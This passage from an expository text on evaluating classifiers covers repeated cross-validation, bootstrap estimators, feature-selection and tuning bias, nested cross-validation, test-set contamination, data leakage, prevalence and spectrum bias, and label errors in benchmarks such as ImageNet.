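The interval also has to match the claim. Bates and colleagues' theorem on least squares, described earlier, implies that cross-validation estimates the average error of a method better than the error of the finished model. They saw the same pattern in simulations of logistic regression, though the cross-validation score did track the finished model's error weakly. For least squares with many features, the expected squared distance between the score and the finished model's true error is approximately

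bias² + variance of the score + variance of the finished model's true error

The last term is the training variance again. It enters here because the testers never test the finished model itself.

### How much repeated splitting gains

In direct tests, Eve and colleagues found that using more than five or ten splits often still helps, although Nadeau and Bengio's approximation suggests little benefit. They treated a small part of each large data set as if it were all the data available, and repeatedly split it into 80% for training and 20% for testing. They used the rest to measure each trained model's true performance almost exactly. They repeated the procedure with fresh small data sets, 1,000 times for simulated regression problems and 50 times for real images and reviews.

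The result is expressed as a sample gain, which is how many times larger the test set of a single split would have to be to reach the same precision. The task is to detect metastases in images of lymph node tissue. WideResNet is an image-recognition network, and the "random features" method fits a regression to randomly generated transformations of the inputs.

| Algorithm and data | 5 splits | 20 splits | 200 splits |
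|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression, simulated | 2.7 | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| Small neural network, simulated | 3.3 | 6.8 | 9.9 |
| Random features, simulated | 3.6 | 8.6 | 14.8 |
| WideResNet, tissue images | 5.3 | 11.1 | not run |
| BERT, Yelp reviews | 3.7 | 7.4 | not run |
| XLM-RoBERTa, Yelp reviews | 3.6 | 11.1 | not run |

The figures for real data are rough. The 95% interval for WideResNet at 20 splits is 7.9 to 16.7, and a check on the simulated data suggested that such intervals contain the true value about 90% of the time and that the estimates tend to be slightly too high.

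Ridge regression behaves as the approximation predicts. Its variance of 0.24σ² at 20 splits corresponds to a gain of 1/0.24, or 4.2, and the limit is 5, which corresponds to testing on the whole data set. The WideResNet gain of 11.1 looks impossible at first, because it implies the precision of a single test on about 1,100 images, while the small data sets contained only 500 images each, with 100 in each test set.

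The explanation is model instability. An unstable algorithm produces some models that classify a given image correctly and others that don't. A single test records one answer per image, while repeated splitting records several from different models, and their average approaches the probability that the algorithm gets that image right. Asking a language model each question many times has the same effect. Eve and colleagues' approximate formula for the gain from K splits is

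K / (1 + (K − 1)tr)

where t is the test share and r is the correlation between two models' results on the same case. If all models make the same mistakes, r is 1 and the gain can't exceed 1/t, which is 5 for a test share of 20%. If r is 0.5, the gain is 6.9 after 20 splits and its limit is 10.

The advice to "split repeatedly" is therefore compatible with the data setting a lower limit on the noise. This limit comes from differences in difficulty between the cases that happen to be in the data set, and only new independent cases can lower it. Unstable algorithms start with more removable noise, so they need more splits to reach the limit. Very small data sets also gain less from repeated splitting. With five training cases, Eve and colleagues found gains of 2.2 to 2.9 from 20 splits for the four simulated algorithms they tried.

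After three splits, researchers can estimate r from the cases that appeared in more than one test set, without running more splits. If r is close to 1, further splits are unlikely to be worth the computing time. If r is low, the gain from further splits could be large, but this is not guaranteed.

Researchers who use neural networks often keep one split and retrain with several seeds instead of drawing new splits. This averages out the variation between seeds but not the variation from which cases land in the test set. With 100 training cases, 20 training runs on a fixed split gave the small neural network a gain of 2.1, compared with 6.7 for 20 new splits. Ridge regression has no randomness in training, so retraining it on the same split gave no gain, while new splits gave a gain of 3.9.

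A sample gain of 11 applies only to test noise, not to the total variance, because Eve and colleagues subtracted each model's true performance from its test score before calculating the variances. All the models from one data set share most of their training cases, so if those cases are unusually good or bad for training, every split is affected. Eve and colleagues report that the covariance between raw scores is typically ten to a thousand times as large as the covariance after the subtraction. Their simulations exaggerate the difference, because each repetition also drew a new regression problem, but the covariance between raw scores is clearly larger. For a claim about a method, repeated splitting within one data set leaves most of the variance between training sets in place.

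This also limits how much repeated splitting helps in comparing algorithms. Averaging over many splits made the better algorithm more likely to score higher when the true difference was clear. Significance tests within a single cross-validation run detected the same differences far less often, and more splits did not change that.

### Bias that every split shares

Splitting repeatedly does nothing about an error that affects the whole data set. If b is the bias, the mean squared error of the average over K splits is

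b² + σ²/K + τ(K − 1)/K

If a flaw in the study inflates the score by 0.08, the typical distance from the truth for the 100 cases in the table above is 0.104 with one split and 0.086 with 20, and more splits can't bring it below 0.085. The flaw could be that all the cases come from one unusually easy source, or that the splits separate spectra instead of batches. The Raman experiment had the second flaw, and its 100 repetitions agreed closely on a sensitivity that was about 0.6 too high for new batches. More splits of the same size also don't change the bias that comes from the surrogate models' smaller training sets. Eve and colleagues point out that if the reference labels come from a systematically wrong rule of thumb, the score converges on the model's agreement with that rule instead of its accuracy.

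## Which choices in the validation procedure bias the result?

Some of the errors that every split shares come from the validation procedure. Developers can often remove these without collecting new data, by changing what they do before and after the split. One of them, training on too few cases, makes a classifier look slightly worse than it is. Most of the others make it look better, and the worst can make a classifier trained on pure noise look like a working diagnostic test.

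### Surrogate models trained on fewer cases

More training cases usually help, so the surrogate models in cross-validation tend to be worse than the finished model and the score comes out too low. The size of the bias depends on how steep the learning curve still is. Suppose a method's error rate falls with the number of training cases N as

error = 0.08 + 2/N

With 100 cases, the finished model has an error rate of 0.100. Five-fold cross-validation trains on 80 cases at a time, and the curve gives 0.105 for those models. On a curve of this shape, k-fold cross-validation overstates the error by the second term, 2/N, divided by k − 1. The bootstrap in the table trains on cases drawn with replacement and tests on the cases not drawn.

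| Procedure | Share of cases used in training | Expected error, 100 cases (true value 0.100) | Expected error, 25 cases (true value 0.160) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-fold | 50% | 0.120 | 0.240 |
| Bootstrap, left-out cases | about 63% | 0.112 | 0.205 |
| Five-fold | 80% | 0.105 | 0.180 |
| Ten-fold | 90% | 0.102 | 0.169 |
| Leave-one-out | 96% to 99% | 0.100 | 0.163 |

With five or more folds, this bias is usually much smaller than the random error. For 25 cases and five folds, the bias is 0.02 and the standard error is about 0.07. Saeb and colleagues measured a slightly lower error rate with thirty folds than with two, which fits this pattern.

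Training on part of the data biases the estimate only relative to the accuracy of a model trained on all of it. Eve and colleagues note that repeated random splitting is unbiased for the training size it uses, regardless of the number of splits. A researcher who reports the accuracy of "this method with 80 training cases" therefore does not need to correct it for training size.

### Cross-validation or the bootstrap

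Leave-one-out has the least bias in the table, but Héberger and Kollár-Hunek (2019), in *Comparison of validation variants by sum of ranking differences and ANOVA*, repeat the standard textbook advice that its variance can be high and that five or ten folds are a good compromise. The bootstrap reduces variance further by averaging over many resampled training sets, but each set contains only about 63% of the distinct cases, so the estimated error is too high.

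Statisticians have tried to cancel this bias with one that points the other way. A model's error on its own training cases is too low, so the .632 estimator mixes the two:

0.368 × training error + 0.632 × error on left-out cases

The mixture fails for models that memorise. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each case the label of the most similar training case, so its training error is zero. On pure noise with two equally common classes, its error on left-out cases is 0.50 and the mixture gives 0.316, as if the classifier had learned something. The later .632+ estimator replaces 0.632 with a weight

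w = 0.632/(1 − 0.368r)

and gives the training error the remaining 1 − w. Here r measures overfitting: it is the gap between the left-out error and the training error, divided by the gap between the error of guessing and the training error. For the nearest-neighbour classifier on noise, r is 1, so w is 1 and the estimate is 0.50, as it should be.

This history explains some conflicting advice. Martin and Hirschberg (1996) preferred cross-validation with ten or more folds, partly because they found the older .632 estimator biased for nearest-neighbour classifiers. Efron and Tibshirani (1997) found that .632+ substantially outperformed cross-validation in 24 simulation experiments. In *A Study of Cross-Validation and Bootstrap for Accuracy Estimation and Model Selection*, Kohavi instead looked for the best way to choose between models. After more than half a million training runs, he recommended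 ten folds with the classes balanced across them, even when there is enough computing power for more folds. All of these methods give estimates much closer to the true performance than the procedures described next.

### Selecting variables before splitting

A gene-expression study may measure thousands of genes in a few dozen tissue samples, and most of the genes have nothing to do with the disease. Developers therefore pick out the useful ones, and it is tempting to do it like this:

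1. Rank the genes by how well they separate tumours from normal tissue in all the samples.
2. Keep the best few.
3. Cross-validate a classifier that uses only those genes.

The samples held out in step 3 were already used to choose the genes in step 1. Among 2,000 irrelevant genes, about 100 will differ between the classes at the 5% significance level by chance, and the most extreme will differ by around 3.5 standard errors. Each held-out sample contributed to those chance differences, so the selected genes tend to classify it correctly. They are useless for classifying a new patient, whose data did not contribute to the differences.

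Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, measured this bias on 62 colon samples, 40 from tumours and 22 from normal tissue, each with expression levels for 2,000 genes. In each of 20 trials, they shuffled the labels at random so that no gene could predict them. They trained a support vector machine, which places the boundary between classes as far as possible from the nearest cases, and removed the least useful genes step by step. Leave-one-out cross-validation within the selection process gave an average error close to zero with 128 genes and about 10% with eight.

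Repeating the gene selection inside every training set gave an estimated error between 0.40 and 0.45, which is about what guessing would give with these unequal classes. Always answering "tumour" would give an error of 0.35, and random answers in the same proportions as the labels would give 0.46.

With the true labels the bias was smaller, because some genes do carry information. Another classifier, Fisher's linear discriminant, had an uncorrected error of 6.5% with three genes and a corrected error of about 15% with more than seven. On a set of leukaemia samples, the correction raised the error from zero to about 5%. An earlier analysis of the same data averaged its results over 200 random splits but still reported errors of 10.7% and 0%, because it had chosen the genes from all the samples before splitting them.

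The remedy is to repeat the gene selection from scratch in each training set. The selected genes will then differ between folds, which often have only a few in common. This variation is acceptable because the score is meant to describe the whole procedure, including how its choice of genes varies from sample to sample.

Camacho (2025), in *A Set of Rules for Model Validation*, calls selection before splitting an unfortunately widespread practice and extends the rule against it to other steps that learn from many cases at once. If developers centre each variable on its mean, they should calculate the mean from the training cases and use it to centre the test cases. Centring normally causes far less bias than gene selection, because the mean does not use the labels. Normalising a spectrum by its own statistics is harmless, because developers can do the same calculation on every new spectrum.

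### Reporting the best of many models

Developers also choose between algorithms and settings, usually by comparing their scores. If K models are all exactly 80% accurate, the number of correct answers each gives on the test set follows a binomial distribution. Each model's score averages 80%, but the highest of the K scores averages more because it comes from the model that had the most luck. The table gives the expected highest score when the models make their mistakes independently.

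| Models tried | 100 test cases | 1,000 test cases | 10,000 test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| 10 | 0.860 | 0.819 | 0.806 |
| 100 | 0.894 | 0.831 | 0.810 |
| 1,000 | 0.918 | 0.840 | 0.813 |

Choosing the model with the highest measured accuracy turns random error into systematic error. That measurement is roughly the true accuracy plus a multiple of the standard error, and the multiple grows slowly, from 1.5 for ten models to 2.5 for a hundred. More test cases therefore reduce this bias, although they don't reduce most other biases in a classifier study. The bias is also smaller when the models are similar, because they tend to be right by chance on the same cases. If the results of any two models have a correlation of r, the bias is multiplied by about √(1 − r), so a correlation of 0.75 halves it.

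Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, tested whether choosing a classifier's settings by cross-validation biases the cross-validated error. They generated at least 1,000 data sets of 40 cases, half in each class, with 6,000 features unrelated to the class. For each data set they tried a range of settings, kept the one with the lowest cross-validated error, and measured that classifier's true error on 20,000 new cases. The true error was 50%, but the cross-validated error of the chosen setting averaged 37.8% for a shrunken centroids classifier and 41.7% for a support vector machine. In more than a fifth of the data sets, the cross-validated error was over 20 percentage points too low. For the support vector machine, Varma and Simon repeated the feature selection in every fold, so choosing among the settings was enough to cause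 the bias.

The effect is smaller in more ordinary conditions. In *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, Cawley and Talbot (2010) tested a classifier with only two tunable settings on 13 benchmark data sets, each with at least 140 cases and some real signal. On every data set, tuning once on all the data before cross-validation gave a lower estimated error than tuning afresh in each fold, by 0.02 to 1.19 percentage points.

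A bias of one percentage point is about as large as the typical difference between competing algorithms, though it may not matter to someone deciding whether a classifier is useful. The bias also doesn't cancel when all the competitors use the same flawed procedure. Cawley and Talbot examined a common shortcut, in which researchers tune on the first five of 100 random partitions of the data and use the median settings for all 100. On a heart disease data set, this lowered the measured error of one classifier by 1.01 points and that of another by 0.27. The shortcut favoured the first classifier significantly on five of the 13 data sets. It helped most where the tuning was least reliable, because taking a median hides the bad choices that an unreliable tuning method makes in real use.

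### Nested cross-validation

Varma and Simon's solution is to treat the tuning as part of the training and to cross-validate the two together:

1. Divide the data into outer folds, keeping each patient or batch in one fold.
2. Set one outer fold aside.
3. Run the complete development process on the remaining data. For every candidate setting, run an inner cross-validation that includes any variable selection. Choose the best setting and train a model with it on all of the remaining data.
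4. Test this model on the fold set aside in step 2.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every outer fold and average the test scores.
6. To obtain the finished model, run step 3 on the whole data set. Report the average from step 5 as its estimated performance and discard the winning score from the inner cross-validation.

With five outer folds, five inner folds and 20 settings, step 3 trains 101 models each time it runs, and the whole procedure trains 606 in total. A separate test set would serve the same purpose with far less computation, but *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) advises against a single held-out set when the data set is small.

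For shrunken centroids on noise, nested cross-validation gave an average error of 54.2%, much closer to the true 50% than 37.8% was. Varma and Simon attribute the remaining 4.2 points to training on 39 cases instead of 40. That can't be the reason, because on noise the error is 50% for any number of training cases. A more likely cause is that they left out one case at a time from two classes of 20. The training data then contain 19 cases of the held-out case's class and 20 of the other, so a classifier that favours the larger class is wrong more than half the time. A classifier that always predicts the larger class would have an error of 100%. Larger folds with the same class proportions as the full data set avoid this problem.

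Tuning is not a fault in itself. Eve and colleagues count the search for settings, early stopping and the choice between saved versions of a model as parts of the learning method, provided that they use only the training data. The method may well choose a setting that did best in the inner comparison by luck. The outer test result includes any resulting loss of performance, which a user of the method needs to know about. For the same reason, a fair comparison of algorithms includes their tuning. Passos lists the amount of tuning among the hidden influences on published results for near-infrared spectra. An algorithm tuned with 500 trials has an advantage over a rival tuned with five, and readers can't see this from the algorithm's name.

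### Repeated use of a public test set

The selection effect also occurs across a research community when many teams use the same public benchmark. Each team may test only a few models, but together they test thousands on the same cases, and readers notice the highest scores. According to the table above, the highest-scoring of 1,000 equally good models would score only 0.013 above its true performance on a test set of 10,000 cases.

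The gain can be much larger if people use past scores to build the next model. Suppose someone submits 1,000 sets of random answers to a test with 10,000 yes-or-no questions and learns only the score of each set. They reverse every set that scored below 0.5, then take a majority vote over all 1,000. After the reversals, the sets score about 0.5 + 0.4/√n on average, where n is the number of questions. A majority vote over K sets has an expected score of about Φ(0.8√(K/n)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In this example, the vote's expected score is about 0.60 even though the original answers were random guesses, while the best single set would score about 0.52.

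Researchers don't normally work like this, and on two heavily used benchmarks the damage has been smaller than many people feared. Scores fell on Recht and colleagues' rebuilt versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but the gains from older to newer models were larger there than on the original images. Those gains should have shrunk if they had come from years of tuning to the old test sets. Part of the likely explanation is the size of the original test sets (10,000 and 50,000 images) and the similarity of the models' mistakes. Neither protection is guaranteed for a medical data set with 200 patients, where the standard error is many times larger and a model can gain more by luck.

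### Test questions in the training data

Results for language models can be biased more directly, through what researchers call contamination. Developers train these models on enormous amounts of text from the web, where many benchmarks are available with their answers. A model trained on a test question may reproduce the answer instead of working it out.

Let a be the model's accuracy on unseen questions, b its accuracy on questions that it has seen, and c the fraction of the test that it has seen. The expected score is

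a + c(b − a)

If a model's true accuracy is 0.70, but it scores 0.95 on 20% of the test questions and 0.70 on the rest, its overall score is 0.75. With 1,000 questions, the 95% interval is about 0.72 to 0.78, which excludes the true accuracy.

Outsiders rarely know c, because most developers don't publish their full training data. Searching for exact copies gives only a lower limit on c, since translations, paraphrases and discussions of a question can also reveal its answer. Testing on newly written questions avoids the problem, but the score may also fall because the new questions are harder. A second model whose training ended before the old questions appeared can help separate the two explanations. If its score falls by four points on the new questions and the suspect model's falls by ten, contamination accounts for about six points of the suspect model's fall, assuming that the change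 in difficulty affects both models equally.

Contamination does not distort a claim about the published questions alone, as in Wang's driving theory test, but only a claim about similar questions.

### Algorithms that choose representative samples

Chemists often split their data with the Kennard-Stone algorithm, which is meant to make the training set cover the full range of the measurements. It first selects the two samples farthest apart. It then repeatedly adds the sample that is farthest from its nearest selected neighbor until the training set is full, and the remaining samples become the test set.

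The samples that Kennard-Stone leaves for testing are not a random sample of the data. For example, suppose a classifier labels patients as diseased if a single blood marker is above 5. Ten healthy patients have values from 1 to 5.6, and ten diseased patients have values from 4.4 to 9. The classifier is wrong only about the highest healthy patient and the lowest diseased one, so its accuracy on all 20 is 0.90. If the developers run Kennard-Stone within each class, the first step puts the highest and lowest patient of each class into the training set. Both misclassified patients are then always in training, and the test accuracy is 1.00.

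Running the algorithm on all 20 patients together can have the opposite effect, because it begins with the two extremes at 1 and 9, which are the easiest to classify. The direction of the bias therefore depends on the data and on how the developers apply the algorithm. Xu and Goodacre (2018), cited by Camacho, compared splitting methods and found that systematic sampling of this kind estimates model performance poorly. Camacho adds that no such selection happens in practical use, so anyone who relies on it should justify it and preferably combine it with other methods. Developers can still get a well-spread training set by setting aside a random test set first and running Kennard-Stone on the rest.

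### Types of leakage and how often they occur

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, sort such mistakes into eight types of leakage in three groups.

| Group | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training and test data not separated | No test set | Scoring a model on its own training cases |
| | Preprocessing on both together | Duplicating cases of a rare class before the split, so that copies land on both sides |
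| | Feature selection on both together | Choosing genes from all the samples |
| | Duplicates | The same image in the training and test sets |
| Illegitimate features | Inputs that give away the answer | Predicting high blood pressure from the use of drugs that treat it |
| Test set does not match the claim | Temporal leakage | Training on data from after the test period |
| | Dependence between training and test cases | The same patient on both sides |
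| | Sampling bias in the test set | Leaving out borderline cases of autism |

The last type is leakage only in a broad sense, because no information from the test set reaches the model. Kapoor and Narayanan include it because, like the others, it usually makes the score too high.

Their article found leakage in 294 papers from 17 fields. The running list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, last updated in May 2024, has 648 affected papers from 30 fields. These include 156 of the 171 papers in a review of legal research and 11 of the 58 in a review of software engineering. Leakage also occurs in prominent journals. A 2020 cancer paper in *Nature* had more than 600 citations before anyone found the leakage, according to AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science*.

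These counts don't show what share of all papers has the problem. Kapoor and Narayanan compiled them from reviews that had already found errors, and some of those reviews examined only a handful of papers. They describe their total as a lower bound, because most reviewers read the articles without checking the code. In their own study of civil war prediction, they found four papers with errors that were not visible in the text. All four had reported that complex machine learning models clearly outperformed logistic regression, a much older method. In one, the researchers had filled in missing values for the training and test data together. Two others had reused a data set prepared that way, and the fourth had used inputs that stood in for the outcome. Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did not substantially outperform logistic regression.

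## Which properties of the data set bias the result?

Developers can avoid every mistake in the last section and still report a score that is wrong for the patients the classifier will be used on. The test set may contain too many sick people or too few difficult cases, all the measurements may come from one hospital, or some reference labels may be wrong. Splitting the data correctly doesn't fix these defects, because the training and test cases share them.

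### Class frequencies

Let π be the prevalence, the fraction of patients who have the disease. Then

accuracy = π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × specificity

positive predictive value = π × sensitivity / [π × sensitivity + (1 − π)(1 − specificity)]

Suppose developers test a classifier on equal numbers of diseased and healthy patients and find a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80. A clinic then uses it on patients, 5% of whom have the disease.

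| | Test set, 50% diseased | Clinic, 5% diseased |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.875 | 0.81 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.83 | 0.20 |
| Negative predictive value | 0.94 | 0.997 |
| Accuracy of always answering "healthy" | 0.50 | 0.95 |

Four in five of the clinic's positive results are false alarms, because there are 19 healthy patients for every diseased one and a fifth of the healthy patients test positive.

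Anyone who knows the clinic's prevalence can correct for this by putting it into the formulas, but the correction increases the random uncertainty. With 250 test patients in each group, the standard error of the accuracy rises from 0.014 to 0.024, because the corrected figure depends almost entirely on the 250 healthy patients. The positive predictive value is also sensitive to the prevalence, and could be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.26 if the clinic knows only that the prevalence is between 3% and 7%.

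Camacho simulated a classifier on ten test sets of 1,000 cases. The classifier made 198 to 234 mistakes when 30% of the cases were positive and 112 to 135 when 1% were. With 1% positives, always answering "negative" would make only about ten mistakes, so the classifier looks worse than this constant answer when judged by accuracy. It did better than the constant answer when Camacho counted each missed positive as 100 false alarms. On average, the AUC does not depend on class frequencies, but about ten positive cases are too few to estimate it precisely. It ranged from 0.77 to 0.89 with 1% positives, compared with 0.84 to 0.86 with 30%.

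### Case mix

The correction for prevalence assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same in the clinic as in the test. They usually differ if the developers tested the classifier on clear cases of the disease and healthy volunteers. Suppose a classifier labels a patient diseased when a blood marker is above 2, and the marker has a standard deviation of 1 within each group of patients.

| Group | Average marker | Fraction classified correctly |
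|---|---|---|
| Healthy volunteers | 0 | 0.98 |
| Patients with a similar illness | 1.2 | 0.79 |
| Early disease | 2.5 | 0.69 |
| Advanced disease | 4 | 0.98 |

Testing a classifier on advanced cases and healthy volunteers gives a sensitivity and specificity of 0.98. If half of the clinic's diseased patients are at an early stage, and half of the others have a similar illness, the sensitivity there is 0.83 and the specificity is 0.88. Moving the threshold can raise one only by lowering the other. Both are lower in the clinic because each is an average over several kinds of patient, and the test included none of the kinds whose scores are near the threshold. Medical researchers call this spectrum bias.

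Lijmer, Mol and colleagues (1999), in *Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests*, estimated the size of this bias using the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive result in diseased people divided by the odds in everyone else. Studies that compared known patients with a separate control group gave odds ratios about three times as high as studies of ordinary clinical populations, with a 95% interval of 2.0 to 4.5. A threefold difference is equivalent to reporting 0.90 for both sensitivity and specificity when a clinical study would find about 0.84.

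A gap in the test data is harder to notice when the training data have the same gap. Camacho gives the example of genetic data, in which people of European ancestry are over-represented. A model trained and tested mainly on their data can score well without any evidence that it works for other people.

### Hospitals and instruments

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, used 158,323 X-rays from three American hospital systems. They trained a neural network on those from two, the National Institutes of Health and Mount Sinai. Its AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two systems but 0.815 (95% interval 0.745 to 0.885) on X-rays from the third, Indiana University.

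Part of the 0.931 AUC came from recognising the hospital. Pneumonia appeared in 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays but only about 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health, so ranking X-rays by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. Networks could identify the hospital system for more than 99.9% of the X-rays. When the team resampled the training data so that both systems had the same pneumonia rate, the difference between internal and external performance was no longer significant. Splitting the data by patient could not have revealed the problem, because X-rays of new patients at the same hospitals have the same identifying features.

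Koddenbrock and colleagues point out that the optics of each Raman set-up also distort both the peaks and the background of a spectrum. In *Comparability of Raman Spectroscopic Configurations* (2020), Shuxia Guo, Beleites and colleagues compared 35 devices at 15 institutes in seven European countries. Spectra of the same substances differed in the position, height and width of their peaks and in their noise. The experiment did not measure how much accuracy a classifier would lose because of these differences.

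In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Raman Spectroscopy Across Open-Source Datasets*, Sineesh and Kamsali (2026) measured such a loss from a change in the samples. They trained classifiers on mineral spectra from a data set meant for work on Mars, then tested them on slabs of rock. One convolutional network identified the minerals in clean gabbro with 97.8% accuracy, but with 42.3% accuracy when basalt dust covered half of the surface. The standard deviation between training runs was under three percentage points in both conditions, so random variation in training can't explain the drop. All the spectra were recorded with the same model of spectrometer, and changing to another could reduce accuracy further.

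### Errors in the reference labels

Suppose a classifier with two classes has a true accuracy of p, and each reference label has a probability e of being wrong, independently of the classifier's mistakes and equally for both classes. The classifier's answer matches the label if both are right, which has probability p(1 − e). It also matches if both are wrong, because with two classes there is only one wrong answer to give. Therefore

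observed accuracy = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e

For p = 0.95 and e = 0.05, the observed accuracy is 0.9025 + 0.0025 = 0.905. Testers who know e can recover the true accuracy as (observed accuracy − e)/(1 − 2e). If they know only that e is between 0.03 and 0.07, an observed accuracy of 0.905 corresponds to a true accuracy between 0.93 and 0.97.

Mistakes that the classifier shares with the labeller raise the score instead. Let c be the probability that both are wrong on the same case. The probability that both are right is p − e + c, so

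observed accuracy = p − e + 2c

This is higher than p whenever c is more than half of e, which means that the classifier repeats more than half of the labeller's mistakes. For the same p and e, the results are:

| Fraction of the labeller's mistakes that the classifier repeats | Observed accuracy (true value 0.95) |
|---|---|
| 5% (independent) | 0.905 |
| 50% | 0.950 |
| 80% | 0.980 |
| 100% | 1.000 |

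Training and test labels are likely to share errors when the same people or the same method produced both. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) relabelled all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set, which researchers use as a test set. About 12% of the original labels were wrong, and a third of the images showed objects from several classes, any of which the new labels count as correct. With the new labels, the accuracy of GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, rose from 72.5% to 77.6%, while the accuracy of EVA-02, a model trained on ImageNet's own labels, rose only from 91.33% to 91.38%.

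The published accuracies imply that EVA-02 had repeated the wrong label on at least a third of the 4,150 images that had a wrong label and a valid alternative. It lost credit for these and gained about as much elsewhere, so its total hardly changed. Some of the shared mistakes are natural confusions, such as between two snake species that look nearly identical. Others probably reflect patterns in how ImageNet was labelled. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) examined 650 images in which most annotators thought the main object was not the labelled one. Models still predicted ImageNet's label for these images with high accuracy.

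A data set's labels can be faulty. A collection of Raman spectra used by Sineesh and Kamsali has 32 classes of pharmaceutical compounds, but two of them, "4-methyl-2-pentanone" and "methyl isobutyl ketone", are the same substance. The two names account for 44 of the 704 test spectra, so a classifier that recognised every substance and guessed between the names would score about 97%. A support vector classifier scored 97.2%, and 100% once the researchers merged the names. SANet, a neural network, had the highest score before the merger, 99.6%, because it usually told the two names apart. Since there is no chemical difference between them, it must have relied on something else, perhaps the measuring session. Because of the duplicate label, SANet ranked above classifiers that identified every substance correctly.

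Testers can look for mistakes that a model shares with the labellers by correcting the labels and checking whether the model's score falls. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) did this for a test in which models choose the intended meaning of a word. Of the 211 items with a changed label, GPT-5.5 gained credit for 190 and lost it for 5, so it had rarely repeated the old labels on these items. This is weaker evidence about the rest of the test, because experts reviewed the items on which a panel of models most strongly contested the old label. They would rarely have seen an item on which the models made the same mistake as the labellers.

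Label errors also accumulate in benchmarks that are meant to be hard. Developers often build these by keeping only the questions that current models fail, but a correct answer also counts as a failure if the label is wrong. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) applied such a filter to ImageNet using 66 classifiers. All of them failed on 1,892 images, and 61% of those had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of all images. The filter kept about 21% of the wrongly labelled images but less than 2% of the correctly labelled ones. Manual checking can prevent this. For ImageNet-A, people picked out clear images after filtering, and about 10% of its labels are wrong, no more than in ImageNet itself.

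In difficult subjects, label errors can make a model's score much too low. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists audit six benchmarks. On CMT-Benchmark, a test of condensed matter theory, they corrected the question or answer for 29 of the 50 problems and dropped one. GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2% with the same grading method. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, its score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%, but this comparison is less direct because the auditors removed 86 of the 202 questions. The model answered about 95 correctly before and 91 after, so the rise comes from the smaller denominator. The auditors also reviewed only questions on which every attempt by that model had been marked wrong, so any flawed question with an attempt marked correct stayed in the set.

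Errors can also spread from one benchmark to another. Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, traced some to older data sets that developers had copied without checking. Land's method flags questions on which stronger models are marked wrong more often than weaker ones. Of the 200 questions it flagged most strongly, 95% were mislabelled.

### The ImageNet replication

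When Recht and colleagues rebuilt ImageNet's test set, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. Most of the drop came from random error in the selection of images.

Recht and colleagues collected candidate images from the photo-sharing site Flickr and showed each to at least ten crowd workers, who decided whether it belonged to a given class. They called the fraction who said yes the image's selection frequency. They then built three test sets from the same candidates, with labels they had checked by hand.

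| Images chosen | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy from the original test set |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original frequencies | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Highest in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

Case mix alone changed accuracy by 14 points, about as much as the difference between the best and worst convolutional networks since 2012. But the matched set should have been no harder than the original, whose images had an average frequency of 0.71.

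*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) uses an analogy with coins to explain what went wrong. One pile contains coins that always land heads, and the other contains fair coins. Someone flips every coin ten times and, to match the first pile, keeps only the fair coins that land heads every time, about one in a thousand. The two groups now have identical records, but in the next ten flips the fair coins will land heads about half the time.

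Flickr images are generally less clear than ImageNet images, which had already passed a selection. If nine out of ten workers accept an image from each source, the Flickr image's acceptance rate is more likely to be too high by chance. The ten workers' acceptance rate is an unbiased estimate for any one image, and its random error would average out over many images if the data set kept them all. Selecting images with high rates keeps too many overestimates, so the errors no longer average out.

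In a simplified model by Engstrom and colleagues, a fraction n/(n + a) of the new test set's images are as clear as ImageNet's, and the rest are as clear as Flickr's. Here n is the number of workers per image, and a depends on how much clarity varies. With a = 4, as in their illustration, the fraction is 71% for ten workers and 91% for forty. Adding more images does not change the fraction.

The team then showed each image in both test sets to forty new workers. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the replication, although the earlier measurements had put the replication two points ahead. The original annotations also support the explanation: matching with five workers per image instead of ten increased the drop in accuracy from 12 to 14 points. After adjusting for the difference in clarity, Engstrom and colleagues estimated that 3.6 ± 1.5 points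 of the average 11.7 ± 1.0 point drop remained unexplained.

The adjustment also removes the extra gain that newer models had shown on the new images. Each point gained on the old test set had corresponded to 1.1 points on the new one. The adjusted figure is 1.01 ± 0.09, so the gains still carry over in full.

Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, found several valid labels for about 48% of the new images but only 16% of the old ones. When they accepted any valid label, the gap was below one point for 78 of 315 models but as large as 11 points for others. The comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because different teams had relabelled the two sets, and more generous labels for the new set would shrink the gap by themselves. An earlier study by Shankar and colleagues found several valid labels for 34.4%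 of the new images and 30.0% of the old ones, and Volkov and colleagues found them for 33.3% of the old ones.

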